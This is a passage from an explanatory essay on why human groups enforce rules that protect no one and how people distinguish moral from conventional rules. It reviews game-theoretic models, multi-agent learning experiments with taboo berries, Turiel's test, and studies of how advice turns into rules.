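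People found it more acceptable to penalise behaviour they considered more inappropriate. After Eriksson and colleagues allowed for this, a country's views on how to respond to the greedy triangle were much like its views on how to respond to bad manners. A country's score for gossip based on the triangle alone had a correlation of 0.92 with its score based on all five violations. The correlation was 0.79 for angry remarks and 0.66 for avoidance. These figures are somewhat inflated because the triangle was one of the five violations, and a single cartoon is weak evidence about every rule that protects people.

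Countries differed more in which response they preferred. People in 26 countries rated an angry remark as the most appropriate of the four responses. In the other 31 they rated doing nothing highest, and in 17 of those the most acceptable penalty was gossip, which happens when the offender isn't there. If a machine that had learned to recognise rules from angry remarks were used in one of those 17 countries, it might infer that people there didn't mind broken promises or bare heads.

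## Why do human groups enforce rules that protect no one?

People may enforce a rule only because others would punish them if they didn't. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, showed that punishment can sustain almost any behaviour, whether or not it benefits anyone. Their examples are wearing a tie, being kind to animals and eating the brains of dead relatives.

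The argument is easiest to follow for a group that already keeps a rule. Suppose that obeying it costs a member $e$ in effort, that punishing somebody costs $k$, and that a member who gets punished loses $s$. Everyone obeys, punishes anyone who disobeys, and also punishes anyone who lets a violation pass. A member who disobeys saves $e$ and loses $s$, while a member who lets a violation pass saves $k$ and loses $s$. Nobody gains by doing either if

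$$s > e \quad \text{and} \quad s > k.$$

The benefit to other people, $b$, doesn't appear in these conditions, so the rule will hold equally well whether $b$ is positive, zero or negative. A machine that observes people enforcing a rule therefore can't infer that the rule helps anybody.

It is harder to explain how a group gets to that point. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishing is a service to the whole group, so people who obey the rule but leave the punishing to others do better than the punishers. The group can punish these free-riders too, but then somebody has to punish the people who fail to do that, and so on. A slight tendency to copy the majority may be enough to stop this regress, because each further level of punishment is needed less often. If members accidentally break the rule in 1% of interactions, and others forget to punish 1% of those violations, somebody has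 to punish the forgetful in only 0.01% of interactions. Copying the majority works equally well whether or not the rule is useful.

People seem willing to punish others even when they have little to gain. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) cites laboratory and field evidence that people punish those who don't cooperate, even in one-time interactions.

### Do people really enforce bad rules?

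Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested this with a modified public goods game. In the usual version, each player gets some money and decides how much to pay into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally, so the group does best if everyone pays in, though each player does better by keeping their money. Abbink and colleagues changed the returns so that paying in hurt the group as well as the individual. When players could punish one another, they paid in more, which left the group worse off.

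In a second experiment, most people thought it was socially inappropriate not to pay in, even though not paying was the efficient choice. They thought so whether or not punishment was available. Paying one's share is usually the decent thing to do, so players may have applied an important rule from ordinary life to a game where following it did harm.

The experiment is better evidence that people enforce wasteful rules than that they enforce rules that benefit nobody. In a made-up example, each of four players gets back 20 cents for every dollar in the pot. A player who pays in a dollar loses 80 cents and the other three gain 60 cents between them, so the group loses 20 cents. If the real game worked like this, each player would have had a selfish reason to make the others pay, and the rule would count as important by the payoff test.

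Children enforce rules about sorting things, which are closer to silly rules. MindBlog's *Children universally across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways* (2022) quotes the abstract of a study by Kanngiesser and colleagues, who watched children respond to a peer who was sorting by a different rule from theirs. Children in all the societies intervened, though they differed in how they protested and how much they used gestures. Their interventions predicted whether the other child switched to their rule.

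Adults may be less interested in conformity for its own sake. In a game where two people can each cooperate or act selfishly, bystanders punish a selfish player more severely if the other player cooperated. This looks like dislike of people who break the norm, but *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties* offers another explanation, that punishing selfish people costs less when there are few of them. If so, bystanders in these games are reacting to selfishness rather than to unusual behaviour, and the games can't explain why anyone punishes a man for his feathers.

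### A model in which silly rules carry information

Punishment can explain how a silly rule survives, but not why having one would benefit the group. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think silly rules help people judge whether their neighbours are still willing to punish violations. Someone who sees a stranger scolded for going bareheaded learns that people there enforce rules, and learns it without being the victim of a serious violation such as robbery.

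In the model, the members of a group interact repeatedly. Some members, called punishers, penalise every violation they witness, and the rest never penalise anyone. Each round goes as follows.

1. Each member decides whether to stay in the group or leave it for a payoff of zero.
2. The members who stay meet in random pairs, and chance selects a rule for each pair. The rule is silly with probability $d$, which is the group's density, and otherwise it is important.
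3. Each punisher pays a cost $c$ to signal that she will punish. Everyone can see the signals.
4. Chance makes one member of the pair the potential victim and the other the bystander. Both find out whether the rule is silly or important, which a real newcomer wouldn't be told.
5. A third person, the scofflaw, obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it if not.
6. The victim gains or loses $R$ if the rule is important, and gets nothing if it is silly.

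Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that non-punishers lose nothing, but their printed formulas give non-punishers a gain of $c$, probably by mistake. They take the idea that punishers signal in advance from Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, which models people jointly punishing free-riders when there are enough punishers to make it worthwhile.

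If the share of punishers is $\theta$, the victim of a possible important violation can expect to get

$$\theta R - (1-\theta)R = (2\theta - 1)R.$$

When signalling is free, membership is worthwhile as long as more than half the group are punishers. But members don't know the share of punishers, $\theta$. Each member starts with a belief in the form of a beta distribution, which works like a tally of $\alpha$ punishers and $\beta$ non-punishers. She estimates $\theta$ as $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ and adds one to the appropriate count whenever she meets somebody. A member who leaves stops meeting people and learns nothing more, so she never has a reason to come back.

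Interactions governed by silly rules matter because they let people observe whether others punish violations, without putting anyone at risk. Punishers reveal themselves whether the rule is silly or important, but only important rules expose the victim to a loss.

For the comparison to be fair, adding silly rules mustn't delay the important interactions. Members value a payoff in the next round at only $\gamma$ times the same payoff now, so they would count important interactions for less if silly ones pushed them into later rounds. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore assume that a group with more silly rules fits more rounds into the same time, and discount each round less. If an important interaction is worth $V$ on average, a group with only important rules is worth $V/(1-\gamma)$ in total. In a group with density $d$ and a discount factor of $\gamma_d$, only a share $1-d$ of rounds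 are important, so the total is $(1-d)V/(1-\gamma_d)$. The two are equal when

$$\gamma_d = 1 - (1-d)(1-\gamma).$$

For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and nine silly interactions for every important one, $\gamma_d$ is 0.99. This assumption favours silly rules, because a real dress code takes up time and attention that people could have spent on something else.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then prove that, if signalling is free, the members' uncertainty stops costing them anything as $d$ approaches 1. They measure its cost by the value of perfect information, which is how much better a member would do if she knew exactly how many punishers there were. Their proof uses a simple strategy in which a member stays for

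$$\tau = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-d}}$$

rounds, and then decides once and for all whether to leave. As $d$ approaches 1, the number of rounds grows without limit, so her estimate becomes as accurate as she likes. The expected number of important interactions in that time is

$$(1-d)\tau = \sqrt{1-d},$$

which shrinks to zero. At a density of 0.99, she watches for ten rounds and can expect 0.1 important interactions. At 0.9999, she watches for a hundred and can expect 0.01. She ends up making the same decision as someone who knew the truth all along, and has risked almost nothing to find it out. The best possible strategy must do at least as well as this one, so its disadvantage against perfect information also shrinks to zero.

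The proof applies when nearly all interactions are silly. It doesn't show that a group with three silly rules would benefit from a fourth. It also doesn't cover groups in which signalling takes effort or resources, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied with simulations.

### What happened in the simulations

Each simulated group began with 100 members, and the researchers ran 1,000 groups for each combination of settings. They set $R$ to 1 and tried three scenarios.

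| Scenario | Punishers | Starting tally | Effect of more silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | 30 : 20 | Groups shrink and collapse more often |
| Shaken beliefs | 60% | 1.2 : 0.8 | Groups survive better, if signalling is cheap |
| Fewer punishers | 40% | 1.2 : 0.8 | Groups collapse sooner, if signalling is cheap |

All three starting tallies give an estimate of 60%, but members' confidence in it varies widely. If a member who starts from 30 : 20 meets one non-punisher, her estimate falls to 59%. If she starts from 1.2 : 0.8, it falls to 40%, which is low enough to suggest that the group isn't worth belonging to.

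In the stable group, silly rules were only a burden, because members already knew what they needed to know. Some arithmetic shows how quickly the burden adds up. With 60% punishers, the potential victim of an important violation gains 0.2 on average, and a member is the victim half the time, so each important interaction is worth 0.1 to her. A punisher also pays $c$ in every interaction, and there are $1/(1-d)$ interactions for each important one. Membership is worthwhile for her only if

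$$c < 0.1(1-d).$$

A punisher can still benefit from a group without silly rules if signalling lowers her payoff by up to 0.1, but the limit falls to 0.01 when the density of silly rules is 0.9. The simulations fit this calculation. When signalling lowered payoffs by 0.02, groups with many silly rules collapsed rapidly, and those with the fewest kept their size throughout. Non-punishers don't bear this loss and could have stayed, but nobody would have protected them once the punishers left.

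Silly rules helped when members' beliefs were shaken without good reason. At a silly-rule density of 0.9, about 75% of groups still existed after 250 timesteps, each long enough for an average of one important interaction per member. These groups had an average population of 50. Groups with fewer silly rules were less likely to survive, and those that did lost most of their members before stabilising. The 75% survival rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers counted a group as surviving even if it had only two members left. About half the members left even the high-density groups, although these groups were worth staying in.

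When the share of punishers really had dropped to 40%, membership did people more harm than good, so a quick collapse was the better outcome. Most groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 collapsed within a few timesteps, while those with fewer silly rules took much longer.

The same silly rules can hold a good group together and break up a bad one because they give members more information about whether punishers are in the majority. Without silly rules, a member who starts with shaken beliefs and has been through five important interactions has met five people, and has a 68% chance of judging the majority correctly. At a silly-rule density of 0.9, she has met about fifty people, and her chance rises to 94% if the true share of punishers is 60%, or 90% if it is 40%. These figures ignore members who leave along the way.

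The result depends on punishers being consistent. In the model, someone who punishes one rule violation punishes them all, so people who see someone scolded for a bare head can be certain that the scolder would also punish theft. If some people are strict about clothes but indifferent to theft, silly rules could give their neighbours false confidence that theft would be punished. The survey of 57 societies by Eriksson and colleagues offers mild support for consistency, since countries' views about punishing greed resembled their views about punishing bad manners. But the model assumes that individuals are consistent, and the survey compared countries.

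The model also leaves out the burden of obeying. Only scofflaws obey or break rules in it, and for simplicity Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't count them as members of the group. A silly rule therefore burdens members only with the effort of signalling. An Awá man who spends four hours a day on his arrows bears a far greater burden, and bears it himself. Silly rules are useful in the model only if they take little effort, so the arrows are a poor example of the kind it favours.

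People also have easier ways of finding out whether their neighbours would help them, such as asking them or listening to gossip about the last theft. The model doesn't include any other source of information, so we can't conclude from it that a group with silly rules would do better than one whose members talk to each other.

### Practice at punishing

In the 2018 model, group members know how to punish from the start. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that have to learn how to punish, and finds that a silly rule can give them useful practice.

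The agents move around a small two-dimensional world and eat berries. A separate neural network controls each agent. It starts with random behaviour and learns whatever earns the agent the most points, with no built-in concept of a rule or a punishment. Each population has twelve agents, eight of which play in each 1,000-step episode.

A berry is worth 4 points, and there are plenty for everyone. The pink ones are poisonous. They earn the same 4 points, but 100 steps later the poison takes effect, and every berry the agent eats from then on is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it struggles to learn which one poisoned it. AI researchers call this a credit assignment problem.

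Agents can also zap each other with a beam. Normally the user loses 20 points and the target loses 35, or nearly nine berries' worth. But if an agent eats a berry that the experimenters have made taboo, the other agents see it change colour, though it can't see the mark itself. Anyone who zaps a marked agent makes a net gain of 15 points, and the mark disappears. The marked agent still loses 35 points, so each punishment leaves the group 20 points worse off overall.

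Köster and colleagues compared populations of agents with no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, or taboos on both the poisonous berry and one harmless type. The agents learned to avoid the poison only in populations with a taboo, because the punishment came sooner after the meal than the poison's effects. After the early stages of learning, agents in these populations also earned more in total than those without a taboo, even after subtracting what they lost through punishment.

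Adding the silly taboo raised the total further, but only for part of the training. The researchers divided training into ten periods and compared fifteen populations with one taboo against fifteen with two. The populations with two taboos did significantly better in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, though the difference in the sixth was no longer significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

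The order in which the agents learned suggests why. They first stopped zapping agents that had done nothing wrong, then got better at zapping marked ones, and finally started avoiding taboo berries. Early on, agents with two taboos ate more forbidden berries than agents with one, and got zapped more often. Later, they ate fewer forbidden berries in total, even though twice as many types were forbidden.

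Köster and colleagues attribute this to the different skills needed to enforce and obey rules. Whichever berry an offender ate, enforcement requires an agent to notice the marked offender, chase it and aim the beam, whereas obeying a rule requires recognising the particular berry. A silly taboo gives agents more offenders to practise on. Once they are good at punishing, they quickly and reliably punish anyone who tries a poisonous berry, which makes that berry easier to learn about.

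The researchers checked this by taking agents out of training and putting each one in an otherwise empty room with a single object for up to 30 steps. Agents from the populations with two taboos were quicker to zap a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. This is good evidence that they had learned more, because nobody else's behaviour could affect theirs there.

The link between early punishment and later avoidance is less certain. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth, with a correlation of −0.79. Among those with two taboos, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be chance in a sample of fifteen. The populations with two taboos all punished a lot and rarely ate the poison, so they may have varied too little to show a strong correlation.

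It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the second rule being silly. Any second taboo would give the agents more practice, and a taboo on another poisonous berry would also protect them. In a draft of *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) reply that a group can invent a silly rule at any time, but has to understand what is harming it before it can add an important one. That seems right for hidden dangers like poison, but less so for theft, where the harm is easy to see.

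Even the "important" rule in the experiment protects only the agent that follows it. The poison harms only the agent that eats it, and the berries are plentiful enough that no other agent gains or goes short. By the payoff test, the taboo on the pink berry is therefore in the same category as the cyclist's helmet. This probably doesn't affect the explanation, because agents learn to obey from the punishment and would presumably do the same if the berry poisoned their neighbours, but the experiment didn't include a rule of that kind.

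The experimenters also chose the rules, marked every offender without error and rewarded agents for punishing offenders. A real group would have to do this work itself. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that punishment would evolve, and that higher rewards in a simulation don't show why human societies have silly rules. They also describe their populations as too small to represent a society. The silly rule was also easy to obey, since it put only one of 24 types of berry off limits.

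Practice could matter less for human learners than for these agents. The agents all start untrained at the same time, so none of them punishes well until they have practised, whereas a child grows up among adults who already know how to enforce the rules. But a human group always includes some children, so a benefit that lasted only through the middle of the agents' training might keep recurring among humans.

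The explanation also requires people to apply what they learn about punishing violations of one rule to violations of another. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* examines a similar question, whether people who watch others respond to some violations learn general rules about punishment and apply them to new violations. But learning how severely to punish by watching others is different from getting better at punishing through practice. An adult doesn't need much practice to scold someone for wearing the wrong hat, but may need some to judge when to do it and whether others will back them up.

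### Group markers, sacrifices and accidents

Silly rules may instead help people recognise members of their own group. If neighbouring villages feather their arrows differently, a man's arrows show which village he comes from, so people can choose to deal with those who share their other norms. This fits the case of the Awá man whose odd arrows seemed to show that he was drifting from the group. But a marker has to be visible and different from what the neighbours do, and many silly rules govern behaviour that is neither. A rule about what a family may eat at home, for example, does little to help people recognise strangers.

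A marker can be easy to adopt, but one that requires sacrifice can show commitment in a way that an easy one can't. Someone who gives up hours of every day to follow the group's rules probably intends to stay, so others can trust them with more. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* explores a related idea using holiday gifts, which economists consider inefficient because they often aren't what the recipient would have bought. It treats following such a norm as an investment in social relations that improves later dealings, for instance because people trust each other more.

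The commitment account fits the arrows better than the 2018 model does. On this account, four hours of daily work is useful because it is burdensome, while in the model a heavy burden destroys the group. The two accounts therefore predict that different silly rules will last. If silly rules mainly provide information about punishers, the most burdensome ones should disappear first, especially in stable groups, but if they mainly show commitment, making them easier to follow should make them less useful. Each account could be true of different rules, since a dress code that takes no effort to follow involves little sacrifice.

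It is also possible that silly rules have no purpose. As with the Fijian food taboos, people often can't tell which of their customs keep them healthy. Köster and colleagues give the example of soaking maize in an alkaline solution, which prevents long-term harm to people who depend on maize. A child who copied only the customs whose point she understood might skip the soaking. Copying everything is safer, but it passes on useless customs along with the useful ones. Children also tend to treat the pointless steps they copy as rules for others to follow, which would turn a harmless quirk into a norm.

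Random drift could produce silly rules in much the same way. Suppose a respected hunter happens to prefer dark feathers, others copy him, and a generation later people mock anyone who uses bright ones. Boyd and Richerson's argument explains why the rule then persists, because each person has reason to obey it and punish violators as long as the others do.

Enforcement may have an even simpler explanation. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests that much of it, in adults as well as children, comes from a preference for what is familiar. People generally like sights and sounds they have met before and dislike surprises. Someone who sees a neighbour behaving in an unfamiliar way feels slightly worse and so is less friendly. The neighbour experiences this as a penalty, although the other person may not have had any rule in mind. If this is right, a group will start to enforce almost anything that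 most of its members do, and it will be harder for a machine to tell rules from widespread habits.

Köster and colleagues accept that group markers and indiscriminate copying explain some silly rules, but doubt that they explain how many there are, because obeying and enforcing rules takes effort and a society would do better with only a few. This objection isn't very strong, because societies don't necessarily get rid of rules they would be better off without. If punishment can stabilise anything, silly rules could accumulate as long as they weren't too burdensome. Their number would be evidence against drift only if groups with fewer of them tended to outcompete the rest, and the simulations weren't designed to test that.

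A better test would be to see what happens when a group drops a silly rule. If people used the rule to judge whether their neighbours would punish violations, they should become less sure that others will keep the important rules, particularly after a shock such as a wave of newcomers. If it marked membership, they should have more trouble telling members from outsiders, and if it was a sign of commitment, they should trust each other less. If it was an accident, they should save some time, but little else should change.

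## How do people tell the two kinds of rule apart?

Like the machine in the village, people see their neighbours enforce both kinds of rule, and nobody tells them which ones protect someone. Yet by their fourth birthday, most children distinguish hitting from wearing pyjamas to school when an adult asks them the right questions. The psychologist Elliot Turiel developed these questions in the 1970s and early 1980s.

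### Turiel's test

Turiel was a student of Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that children under about six recognise only one kind of rule and think an act is wrong because adults punish it. Turiel doubted this and designed a test to check it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, which shares its title with Southwood's paper, describes the test and the long dispute that followed.

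The experimenter tells a short story in which somebody breaks a rule, and then asks questions about it. These are typical answers.

| Question | One child hits another | A child wears pyjamas to school |
|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong? | Yes | Yes |
| Would it be wrong if the head teacher allowed it? | Yes | No |
| Would it be wrong at a school in another country? | Yes | No |
| Why is it wrong? | It hurts | It's against the rules |

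Turiel classed a judgement as moral if the child thought the act was wrong whatever the authorities said and wherever it happened. If the judgement depended on both authority and place, he classed it as conventional. He expected children to explain moral judgements by mentioning harm, injustice or rights, and conventional ones by mentioning custom, authority, order or punishment. Some researchers also ask how serious the violation is. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, many studies found the pattern Turiel predicted. Children treated stealing and breaking other people's things as moral violations, and chewing gum in class and calling the teacher by her first name as conventional ones.

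These questions are about what would happen if the rule were different, not whether following it benefits anyone. For example, driving on the left protects people only where most other drivers keep left too. People who think it through should therefore say that driving on the right is fine in America. The test would then class their judgement as conventional, even though keeping left saves lives in Britain.

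The wording of the questions matters too. If the police allowed one British driver to keep right while everybody else kept left, most people would presumably still call it wrong. They might answer differently if the government moved all traffic to the right. Turiel's test is therefore a better guide to whether a rule is arbitrary than to whether it is important. Older children can confuse being arbitrary with being unimportant. *Social Domain Theory*, an online introduction to Turiel's approach, notes that adolescents tend to see conventions as arbitrary, unimportant norms that adults have imposed.

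### Who reacts in a preschool?

Turiel thought children could work out for themselves that hitting is wrong. A child who has been hurt knows that pain is unpleasant, sees another child crying, and compares what happened with what would have happened without the blow. But she can learn that jumping rope indoors is wrong only from someone who knows the rule.

If so, children should get different reactions when they break the two kinds of rule. *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children* (Nucci and Turiel, 1976) reported early results from a study of three- to five-year-olds in ten preschools around Santa Cruz, California. One researcher recorded each violation and how people responded, while another interviewed a child who had seen it. The first four schools provided 98 events, 48 moral and 50 conventional.

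Other children responded to most of the moral violations, but hardly ever to the conventional ones.

| Who responded | Moral violations | Conventional violations |
|---|---|---|
| Only children | 62.5% | 8% or less |
| Only adults | 17.5% | 92% |
| Both | 20% | 8% or less |

The moral column covers three schools because teachers at the fourth, a Montessori school, didn't respond to any moral violations. Children responded to only four conventional violations, and in three of those cases the child was copying what an adult had just done.

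The content of the responses also differed. The children who responded to moral violations were nearly always the victims. Two thirds of them reacted emotionally, such as by crying or shouting, and a third reacted physically, such as by hitting back. When adults stepped in, they usually talked about how the victim felt or gave a reason based on people's needs. They gave only a command in 15% of cases. For conventional violations, 71% of responses included a command or a request, and 24% included a statement of the rule.

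Adults reacted about equally strongly to both kinds of violation, with average intensity scores of 1.42 for moral violations and 1.45 for conventional ones. A child therefore could not have told how much a rule mattered from how cross the teacher got. In one of the angriest examples, a teacher told a boy who had drawn on something with a crayon that he would have to stay after school and scrub it off.

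The final results on who responds were less clear-cut. According to the abstract of Nucci and Turiel (1978), *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children*, adults started almost all the responses to conventional violations, but children and adults responded equally often to moral ones. An adult's response therefore doesn't show that the rule is a convention, but another child's response is fairly good evidence that it isn't.

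Some of this difference comes from how the researchers sorted the events. They counted an event as moral if it led to an injury, a loss, a broken promise or some other injustice, so most of the moral events had a victim who could complain. The interviews are a better check because the children who saw the events had to say whether the act would have been wrong if there were no rule against it. Their answers matched the researchers' classification in 43 of 46 cases in the early data and 83% of cases in the final study. Preschools are also unusual because it is a teacher's job to keep order. In a village without teachers, neighbours would have to scold people about clothes, and a learner might find it harder to tell those neighbours from victims.

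### Harmless acts that people call wrong

Turiel held that people make moral judgements about acts that they think involve harm, injustice or a violation of rights. Richard Shweder and colleagues challenged this in 1987 by asking similar questions of Hindus living around a medieval temple in Bhubaneswar, India, and of Americans in a middle-class neighbourhood of Chicago. Both groups thought it was morally wrong for a man to kick a sleeping dog. But the Indians also thought two acts were serious moral wrongs that the Americans saw nothing wrong with: a son having a haircut and eating chicken the day after his father's death, and a widow eating fish two or three times a week.

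Turiel and colleagues replied that the Indians did see harm in these acts. The Indians believed that if the son ate chicken, his father's soul would not receive salvation. They also believed that fish would excite the widow's sexual appetite, and that if she gave in to it, she would offend her husband's spirit and cause great suffering. On this reading, Indians and Americans agree that harming people is wrong but disagree about what harms them.

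To separate the two explanations, Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias wrote stories in which nobody seemed to get hurt, and asked participants whether anyone had been hurt. In one story, a family cooks and eats its dog after a car has killed it. In another, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. Their 1993 study compared Philadelphia with two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and the poorer Recife. People in Recife were the most likely to treat these acts as moral wrongs, and people in Philadelphia were the least likely. Social class made more difference than city, and poorer participants in all three cities were more likely than richer ones to see the acts as moral wrongs.

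The result is weaker than it looks because Haidt and colleagues didn't use Turiel's full test. They asked whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether the act would be OK in a country where it was common. They didn't ask whether it would be wrong if an authority allowed it. Turiel's supporters reject the question about punishment because people punish both kinds of violation, as the preschool teachers did. In later studies in Mongolia and China, Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues asked whether anyone was harmed and then asked questions much closer to Turiel's. Participants still judged many acts they had described as harmless to be morally wrong.

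The philosopher Shaun Nichols argued that strong feelings explain these judgements better than harm does. He asked people whether it would be OK for a dinner guest to spit in his water before drinking it if the hosts allowed it. Their answers were more like those about hitting than those about pyjamas, but the reason they gave was that spitting was disgusting. People who were less easily disgusted were more likely to say the hosts' permission made it OK.

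But Nichols hadn't asked whether Bill's behaviour affected anyone else. When Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment with that question, 71% of participants said his behaviour affected the other guests badly, and these participants were more likely to say it was wrong even if the hosts allowed it. Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman (2011) say the finding showed that harm, in a broad sense, predicted people's judgements about spitting and sibling incest better than negative feelings did.

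Turiel's claim depends mostly on the phrase "broadly construed". The rule against spitting in one's own glass is silly by the payoff definition, because the guests are revolted but not materially worse off. If disgust counts as harm, Turiel's claim still holds, but it no longer separates rules that protect people from rules that merely matter to them.

Royzman and colleagues proposed narrowing the idea of harm again by distinguishing acts that would hurt somebody whatever people thought of them, such as torturing a puppy, from acts that upset people only because a rule forbids them. Telling these apart requires imagining a society with different rules, and not everyone is good at that. In a 2014 study, people who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it.

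Royzman and colleagues also suggested that Haidt's poorer participants moralised more because poverty had impaired their thinking. They had no evidence for this, because they hadn't compared richer and poorer people. But their basic finding is useful, because someone who insists that a dress code holds everywhere may believe it protects people, or may just have failed to imagine a place without it.

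### Harmful acts that people excuse

If harm makes an act wrong regardless of time, place and authority, people should condemn harmful acts everywhere. Most of the evidence that they do comes from stories suitable for children. In *Harm, affect, and the moral/conventional distinction* (2007), Kelly and colleagues ran an internet study with a much wider range of harmful acts and found that these didn't produce the pattern of answers that schoolyard stories do. Daniel Fessler and colleagues followed this up in seven societies in 2015 and found that people judged harmful acts less bad if they had happened long ago or far away. Between them, the two studies covered acts such as whipping, slavery, theft, wife beating and rape.

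Supporters of the distinction have disputed the methods and analysis of both studies. Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza criticised the first, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*. Piazza and Sousa then challenged the second, arguing that people's judgements don't depend on time and place when an act is unjust. Fessler and colleagues replied that Piazza and Sousa had misunderstood the study.

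People who judge a past act less harshly may still think it was wrong. Someone might blame an eighteenth-century captain less for having his sailors flogged, because everyone around him thought it was normal, and still believe that flogging hurt them as much as it would hurt anyone now. That judgement is about how much to blame the captain, and it doesn't show that the rule against flogging is a convention. Someone who thinks the flogging was acceptable then is making the kind of judgement that Turiel reserved for conventions, such as rules about pyjamas. An experimenter who asks only how bad the act was can't tell these two people apart.

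Asking how serious a violation is may also be a poor way to tell the two kinds of rule apart. In a 2002 conference paper, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker reported that when they matched conventional violations with moral ones that seemed equally serious, children stopped distinguishing between the two kinds and even tended to think the conventional rules were more binding. If that holds up, some earlier results may reflect only that experimenters had compared serious moral violations with trivial conventional ones. A machine that relied on seriousness might then rank a solemn dress code above a small theft.

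People's answers also don't always fall into one class. Nucci and Turiel themselves found in 1993 that orthodox Jewish children thought no authority could lift certain religious rules, but didn't think they applied to everybody. American students in Nichols's experiments said much the same about one breach of etiquette. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry concludes that it is still an open question whether Turiel's criteria pick out moral judgements.

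Small children do distinguish between kinds of rule, contrary to what Kohlberg thought, and people who believe that an act hurts someone are more likely to say that permission wouldn't make it right. But "wrong whatever the authorities say", "wrong everywhere", "serious" and "harmful" are separate properties. Hitting has all four, while slavery, breaking religious food rules and driving on the left each have only some of them, so a machine should learn each property separately.

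Passing the test is also weak evidence of how someone will behave. In 1995 James Blair found that ten psychopathic prisoners judged moral and conventional violations the same way, while ten other prisoners distinguished between them. This seemed to explain why psychopaths harm people so readily. But in a 2012 study of 109 prisoners, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues used a modified version of the test and found no link between psychopathy and performance.

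### Rules that lose their reasons

People need to know what a rule is for to apply any of these criteria, and often nobody has told them. Children will infer a rule from very little evidence. Three-year-olds who have watched an adult do something one way object when a puppet does it differently. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* quotes a typical protest: "No, it does not go like this!"

This tendency may explain some over-imitation, in which children copy steps that don't help with the task. Suppose an adult taps a box with a feather before lifting the lid. A child who taps it too may think tapping helps to open the box. If she then tells off a puppet for leaving out the tapping, she probably thinks it is part of how people are supposed to open it. But experiments by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues suggest that preschoolers copy pointless steps selectively, taking into account the materials a step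 would waste. This would make sense if they suspect a step is a rule but aren't sure it is important, though they may also just dislike waste.

Adults can turn advice into a rule without anyone intending it. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025) showed this in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, using a written version of the telephone game. The first participants read about an island with two kinds of creature, Hibbles and Glerks. In one version, they learned that purple berries are poisonous to Glerks. Each participant then imagined being a Glerk parent and wrote down what they would teach their child. The next "generation" read one of these messages instead of the original text and wrote their own, and so on for four generations. There were five versions of the story, including one about tigers in purple caves, with about 90 people per generation in each.

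The original text did not say that anything was forbidden. But over the generations, more and more participants wrote only a command, such as "Don't eat the purple berries", and did not mention the poison. Later participants were also more likely to think there was a rule. People who had read only the original text rated the statement that the action was forbidden 3.48 out of 6 on average, almost exactly the midpoint. By the fourth generation the average was 4.32. Ratings for whether Glerks were punished for the action rose from 3.21 to 3.82.

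Partington and colleagues attribute this to two small biases. Teachers like to keep things short, and a command is shorter without its reason. Learners tend to hear a command as a rule. Once someone drops the reason, later learners can only recover it by guessing. For example, if one in five people who know the reason leave it out at each retelling, only $0.8^4$, or 41%, of the messages still contain it after four retellings.

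In a second study, the text said only that Glerks don't like purple berries because they think they're icky. The same thing happened, and this time the researchers could compare the messages. Participants who received only a command rated the action 1.25 points higher on "forbidden" than those who received a command with some description of the berries. Participants also came to believe the berries were dangerous. The average rating for "unsafe" rose from 2.68 in the first generation to 4.62 in the fourth, although nobody had any evidence of danger at the start.

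The rule could even come to apply to the wrong group. When the text said the berries were unsafe for Hibbles, the first generation of participants, who were playing Glerks, saw no reason why Glerks shouldn't eat them. By the fourth generation, 44% of the messages simply told young Glerks not to eat them.

In another study, the original text stated that Glerks are not allowed to eat purple berries but gave no reason. Most people passed this on as a rule, but the share who gave only a command fell from 91% to 63% over four generations. More participants added a reason, apparently because they concluded that something the group forbids must be unsafe.

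This makes people's explanations hard to use as evidence. A newcomer at the end of the line might hear "don't eat the purple berries, they're dangerous" whether the berries started out as poisonous, unpleasant or merely forbidden. If a machine asks an Awá man why he smokes his feathers, his answer may be a real reason that survived many retellings or one that somebody made up along the way.

The island is much simpler than a village. All the participants were English-speaking adults in the United States, each learner got one message from one stranger, and nobody could see a Glerk eat a berry and feel fine. Real children can ask why a rule exists, and their parents can remember the reason. Most of the rules in the study also protect only the person who follows them, like a rule to wear a cycle helmet. Partington and colleagues suggest that rules against cheating could have started the same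 way, as advice that cheats get a bad reputation, but they didn't test this.

### Does the rule hold everywhere or only here?

A newcomer who can't find out the reason for a rule can still look at how widely people accept it. Suppose that a rule which really applies to everyone has a 90% chance of being accepted in any given society, and that a merely local rule has a 50% chance. If the newcomer checks $n$ societies and $k$ of them accept the rule, the evidence favours the universal explanation over the local one by a factor of

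$$\frac{0.9^k \times 0.1^{\,n-k}}{0.5^n}.$$

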